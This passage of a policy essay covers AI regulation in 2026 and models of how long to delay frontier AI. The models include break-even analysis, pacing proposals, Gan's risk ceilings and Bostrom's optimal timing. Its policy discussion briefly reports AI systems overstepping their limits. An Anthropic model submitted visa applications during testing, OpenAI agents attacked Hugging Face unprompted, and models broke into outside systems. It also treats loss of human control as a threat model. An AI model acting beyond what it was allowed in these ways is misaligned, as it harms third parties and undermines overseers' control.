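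The federal government is gathering some information of its own. Its AI task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

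Congress has had less information. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that legislators need to see the framework while they are writing their own rules. A decision rule that only the executive branch has seen does little to help companies plan or voters judge whether officials followed it.

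### The Supreme Court and independent agencies

Many proposals for AI regulation relied on an independent federal agency, whose leaders the president could not dismiss over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court largely ruled out such agencies on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six of the nine justices held that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because the commission exercises executive power. They overturned a 1935 precedent but left open whether the Federal Reserve might be different.

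An AI agency that wrote and enforced rules would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress can still create and staff one, but each president could replace its leaders. An election might then change whether the agency restricts a model, even without new evidence about the danger. Experts may also be harder to recruit if their work could lose its purpose every four years.

Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* criticizes the loss of commissions whose members had to reach agreement across party lines, but argues that the decision changes little. Its reasons are that presidents already chose the FTC's chair and that independent agencies were never entirely free of politics.

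Wilf-Townsend proposes giving more of the work to private auditors under federal oversight, since a president could not simply dismiss them. The auditors could also give the public a second opinion when the government declares a model unsafe. He accepts that a badly designed auditing system could be worse than a well-run agency.

Congress could also write the decision rule into the statute. A law that requires an agency to restrict a model once an independent test finds a certain capability leaves a new president less room to change course than a law that only allows the agency to do so. The president's appointees could still delay, but companies or citizens might be able to challenge them in court. The ruling therefore strengthens the case for if-then rules over giving an agency broad discretion and trusting it to use good judgement later.

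State regulators are outside the president's control, so they matter more as long as federal law leaves them free to act. The FTC may try to limit that freedom. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, reports that within days of the *Slaughter* ruling the commission published a policy statement asserting that its own statute could override some state AI laws.

### Will governments use new powers too early?

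In theory, an option cannot have negative value for society if its holder wants what society wants, because the holder can leave it unused. But a government might use a new power to please voters, punish a critic or help a favoured company. Suppose an authority brings society a benefit of 8 if officials use it well and a harm of 12 if they misuse it. Society should create it only if the chance of misuse is below 40%.

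Bullock describes the libertarian version of this worry as a fear that agencies given new tools will imagine problems to use them on, and he admits that he cannot rule this out. He and Winter reply that their measures mostly give officials knowledge rather than power, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers because of the risk of abuse.

Events in 2026 support both the worry and part of the reply. In February, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. A federal court blocked these measures. The export order followed in June. Both times, officials used broad powers they already had, so refusing to create an expert AI agency would not have prevented either action. Better information might have led to a narrower order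 in June, but it would not restrain an official who wanted to punish a company.

The risk of misuse depends more on the kind of power than on how well the government has prepared. A requirement that developers report test results is hard to abuse, though officials could leak the results. An open-ended power to block any model on security grounds is much easier to abuse, and publishing a condition for its use would limit the damage.

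### Will preparation replace action?

Critics on the other side fear that governments will keep preparing and never regulate. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once regulation is clearly needed, but do not define what would make the need clear. One reader of Bullock's article welcomed that it separated building regulatory capacity from using it, and added that deciding when to use it is the harder problem.

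The White House accord partly supports this criticism. It followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, the kind of evidence preparation is supposed to collect. The government responded with voluntary promises. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. If enough politicians agree with Sacks, the accord will make a binding rule less likely.

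Voluntary access has a similar weakness, because a company has the least reason to volunteer a model when the test is likely to go badly. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* raises the question of what happens when government oversight depends heavily on companies choosing to take part.

Winter and Bullock reply that stricter measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so supporters of those measures should back preparation and keep campaigning for more. This argument is persuasive if preparation does not reduce the pressure for further action, but they do not show that it doesn't. Information can increase that pressure. In Australia, for example, the Medicare breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law.

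Legislators can make endless preparation less likely by changing what happens if they do nothing. Under Winter and Bullock's radical optionality, inaction leaves the power to regulate unused, and Congress passes few laws in any year. An if-then rule or a restriction with a fixed starting date takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it. The EU's high-risk rules had a fixed starting date. Legislators postponed it, but they first had to propose an amendment, defend it in public and pass it.

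## What do attempts to put numbers on delay and catastrophe show?

Legislators who set a starting date or trigger for a restriction have to decide how much delay in AI development they would accept to make a catastrophe less likely. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) doubt that standard cost-benefit analysis can settle this, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be near-existential. They discuss several alternatives, including break-even analysis.

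### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't estimate the benefit of a rule can still calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, and then ask whether a benefit of that size is plausible. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy everything at stake. Its probability is p without a delay and q with one, and the delay itself loses a share c of the value. Society then expects to keep 1 − p of the value without the delay and (1 − q)(1 − c) with it. The delay pays when

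p − q > c(1 − p)/(1 − c).

If c is 1% and p is 10%, the right side is 0.9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.9 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10% to below about 9.1%.

The same formula gives the share of the risk that a delay has to remove.

| Value lost by delay | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
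| 1% | All of it | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| 3% | Never pays | 59% | 28% | 3% |

A delay is never worthwhile if it loses a larger share of the value than the probability of catastrophe. It becomes much easier to justify as the risk rises, partly because it loses nothing in the cases where a catastrophe would have destroyed everything anyway.

The value of c depends on how long the benefits of AI would last and how much people care about the distant future. If the benefits would last a century and every year counts equally, a one-year delay loses 1% of them. If they would last forever but people discount the future at 3% a year, a one-year delay loses about 3%. If they would last a million years and nobody discounts the future, it loses a millionth.

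Gibson and Tang think it is reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution. They also want governments to treat a regulatory framework as a set of real options, which officials can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace, or deliberately slow, automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a technology think tank. A week or so later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) set out four ways for the United States to start alone:

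- The government could pause improvements to frontier models for a time, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish. About 5% would be left for making models more capable.
- It could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
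- It could cap the risk each company creates, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors with employee-level access.

The group, which forecasts AI development, would begin with the pause because a pause needs the least preparation. It prefers the risk cap in the long run, since a cap slows companies only when slowing makes them safer. But it warns that risk assessment is subjective, so companies could pressure the assessors and a government could use the cap to punish a company it disliked. It also admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

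The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind in raw capability but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down on its own for about a year before it lost its lead.

In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach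 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls halting or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but recommends legislation that includes speed limits on AI's self-improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

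### Gan's model

Both proposals assume that safety researchers would use the extra time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how productive their research would have to be. Gan's regulator doesn't know how quickly research makes a technology safer, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous.

The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the rate at which it threatens to happen in a given month, is

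[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of operating such a model for a month. The second is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard rises. A slowdown therefore makes the world safer only if people learn enough in the meantime.

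The regulator promises to keep the hazard from three companies together at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents a rival who would otherwise take the lead, so the model leaves out the strategic responses that Tan and Fudenberg and Koh studied.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which implies a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. The lab has 30 months, counting 18 at full speed and the 12 the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both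 promises.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep them at 69% of the assumed productivity. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of the total instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research until the final model is ready.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
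|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% loss is an average over five years. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, which a real company might not survive.

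### Where Gan's inputs come from

The fall from 75% to 8% is part of a worked example, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75%, the 18 months and the year's lead, and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan calls these numbers judgments rather than estimates.

The model's figure for the productivity of safety research also comes from that example. The AI Futures Project supposed that a good system of risk caps would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause with an ordinary amount of safety research, and worked backwards to find that such research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month. The model therefore assumes that a year's delay helps a great deal, and can't be used as evidence that it does. It can help show what else would have to be true if the assumption were right.

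Gan also tests the opposite assumption, that safety research achieves nothing. The minimum shares of computing power then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk, by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later moves through the dangerous stages faster. That result holds only if taking each step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous, which many people who worry about a sudden jump after a pause would dispute.

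A ceiling on monthly risk also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The probability is much lower under Gan's policies only because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A cap on total risk over the whole period would be a more meaningful guarantee.

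Some safety gains may not require any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a policy that keeps capability research at full speed and diverts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Gan estimates that this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The estimate relies on the same assumption about how productive safety research is, but a government could adopt the policy without giving up any of its lead over a rival.

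### Deaths during a delay

Gan measures the harm from delay as lost services. Some of the losses would be permanent, because people will die of diseases that more advanced AI might have helped to cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, centres the case for speed on the deaths that occur during a delay, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but may die while waiting.

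He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

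A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the most useful alternative, launching later. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various combinations of starting risk and yearly reduction, without discounting the future.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 5% | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
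|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The logic is close to break-even analysis with a c of 2.5% a year, since one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19%, when another year would lower it by roughly 2 percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths during that year. The longest delays come from slow but useful research, because very fast research soon delivers most of its benefit and very slow research offers little to wait for.

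Even on assumptions that make delay very harmful, waiting for years is often the best choice in Bostrom's model. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and falling by 10% a year should want a longer delay than anything in the pacing proposals. Discounting can change the result completely. If the initial risk is 50% and research makes no progress, a planner who doesn't discount should launch at once, but one who discounts at 3% a year should never launch.

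### Whose lives count

Bostrom considers only people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If those lives count, a year's delay loses a far smaller share of the value at stake. If humanity's future is worth a million years of life at today's level and the risk of extinction is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in a million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays.

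At that level, however, the calculation stops being useful, because nobody can tell whether a delay would lower the risk by one in a million or raise it by the same amount. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause might backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move development into military programmes, or leave unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. For anyone who cares mainly about future generations, whether a delay reduces the risk matters far more than what is lost by waiting.

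People alive today also have different interests. A healthy young person can wait ten years for a safer launch, while someone who is 85 or seriously ill probably can't. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. But nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk, and many of them might refuse the gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

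A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the more practical objection that people would cite its calculation as support for going faster, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that ethics is complicated, and that working out what one part of it implies is still worthwhile. This is reasonable if people quote the assumptions along with the result. The 97% figure is especially easy to misuse, because the paper's more realistic models often recommend delay at much lower levels of risk.

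### Growth and the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep running an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction, and when it should stop. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run the AI, knowing that each year carries the same risk of extinction.

A simple version of the problem shows what drives the answer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. The planner should stop once that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and care less about getting richer still. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ:

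- If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.
- If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

Both values are within the range economists commonly use. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model where the danger grows with consumption. When γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow. When γ is 1 or lower, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends substantially on how fast the economy grows.

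According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found that society should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as speeding up economic growth. People who are already rich gain little from more money but still gain a lot from extra years of life. The argument for moving fast is therefore much weaker when it relies on economic growth than when it relies on curing diseases. A government could answer part of the argument about curing diseases by letting medical AI continue during a slowdown.

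In these models, stopping is safe, but that may be wrong if society already has technologies that could destroy it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a dangerous period, able to build such technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can then raise the risk each year but still lower the total risk, because society gets through the dangerous period sooner.

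Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) developed this argument by separating the risk that builds up over time from the risk that comes with progress. In Gan's summary, they show that faster technological development can reduce total risk when standing still is not safe. For example, suppose the dangerous period lasts 20 years at the normal speed, with a 1% risk each year. The total risk is then about 18%. Doubling the speed shortens the period to 10 years:

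| Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk over 10 years |
|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | About 10% |
| 2% (doubles) | About 18% |
| 4% (quadruples) | About 33% |

Acceleration helps only if it less than doubles the yearly risk. This is plausible for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, but much less so for an AI that nobody has built yet. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single thing that moves faster or slower. A government can also change the direction of technology, for instance by moving computing power from capability research to safety research, and so get through the dangerous period better protected.

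### When extra time is most useful

If a country can delay for only about a year, it has to decide when to do so. Bostrom would move quickly to a system that is ready for deployment and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is more valuable late in the process, when more capable AIs can help with safety research. Amodei believes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

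Gan's main scenario favours an early pause, because what researchers learn in a month at the start reduces the risk in all the months that follow. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when a pause prolongs exposure to a model that is already dangerous. After month 15.9 of the 18-month scenario, an ordinary month of safety research is no longer worth the delay. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2.

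Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whether safety methods developed for one generation of models still work on the next. Researchers can test this by applying an older method to a newer model and measuring how well it works. Waiting until the last moment also has a practical weakness because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, that moment may have passed by the time everyone agrees it has come.

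### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The AI Futures Project's figure is 75%, while Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, and none comes from observed frequencies, since no such catastrophe has happened. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an early attempt at this kind of calculation from 2021, calls any estimate of the best level of risk very speculative.

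Critics can fairly say that a model turns guesses like these into answers that look far more precise than they are. Anyone who wants a particular answer can usually find inputs that produce it. The models can also contain ordinary mistakes. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, but a programming error affected the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, pausing is best in some cases where the original results showed no pause.

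But a government that refuses to use probabilities still has to choose a policy, and its choice implies a view about them. If it rejects a delay that would lose 1% of the value at stake and remove a fifth of the risk of catastrophe, it is acting as though that risk is below about 5%. Stating this estimate openly lets other people challenge it.

Break-even analysis also shows which disagreements about risk affect the decision to delay. If a delay costs 1%, someone who puts the risk at 10% breaks even when the delay removes 9% of that risk, and someone who puts it at 50% breaks even when it removes 1%. Both should support any delay at that cost that removes a tenth of the risk, so they don't need to agree on the size of the risk first. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject every delay at that cost, so their disagreement with the other two does affect the decision.

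In Gan's scenario, the level of risk matters less than the productivity of safety research. If the full-speed risk were 5% instead of 75%, the policy that cuts it to 8% in the original version would cut it to about 0.3%. That fall of 4.7 percentage points is well above the 0.96 points needed to justify losing 1% of the value at stake. But if safety research achieved nothing, some of the same slowdowns would be harmful at any level of risk.

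Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and a direct measurement may be impossible. Researchers can measure related things, such as how often a new training method stops a model from deceiving its testers, though a method that prevents small failures may not prevent a large one. Even partial evidence could help a lot. In Gan's model, a regulator who can only rule out productivity below 69% of the assumed level has to give up 13% of five years' services to guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who can rule out anything below the assumed level has to give up only 4.1%.
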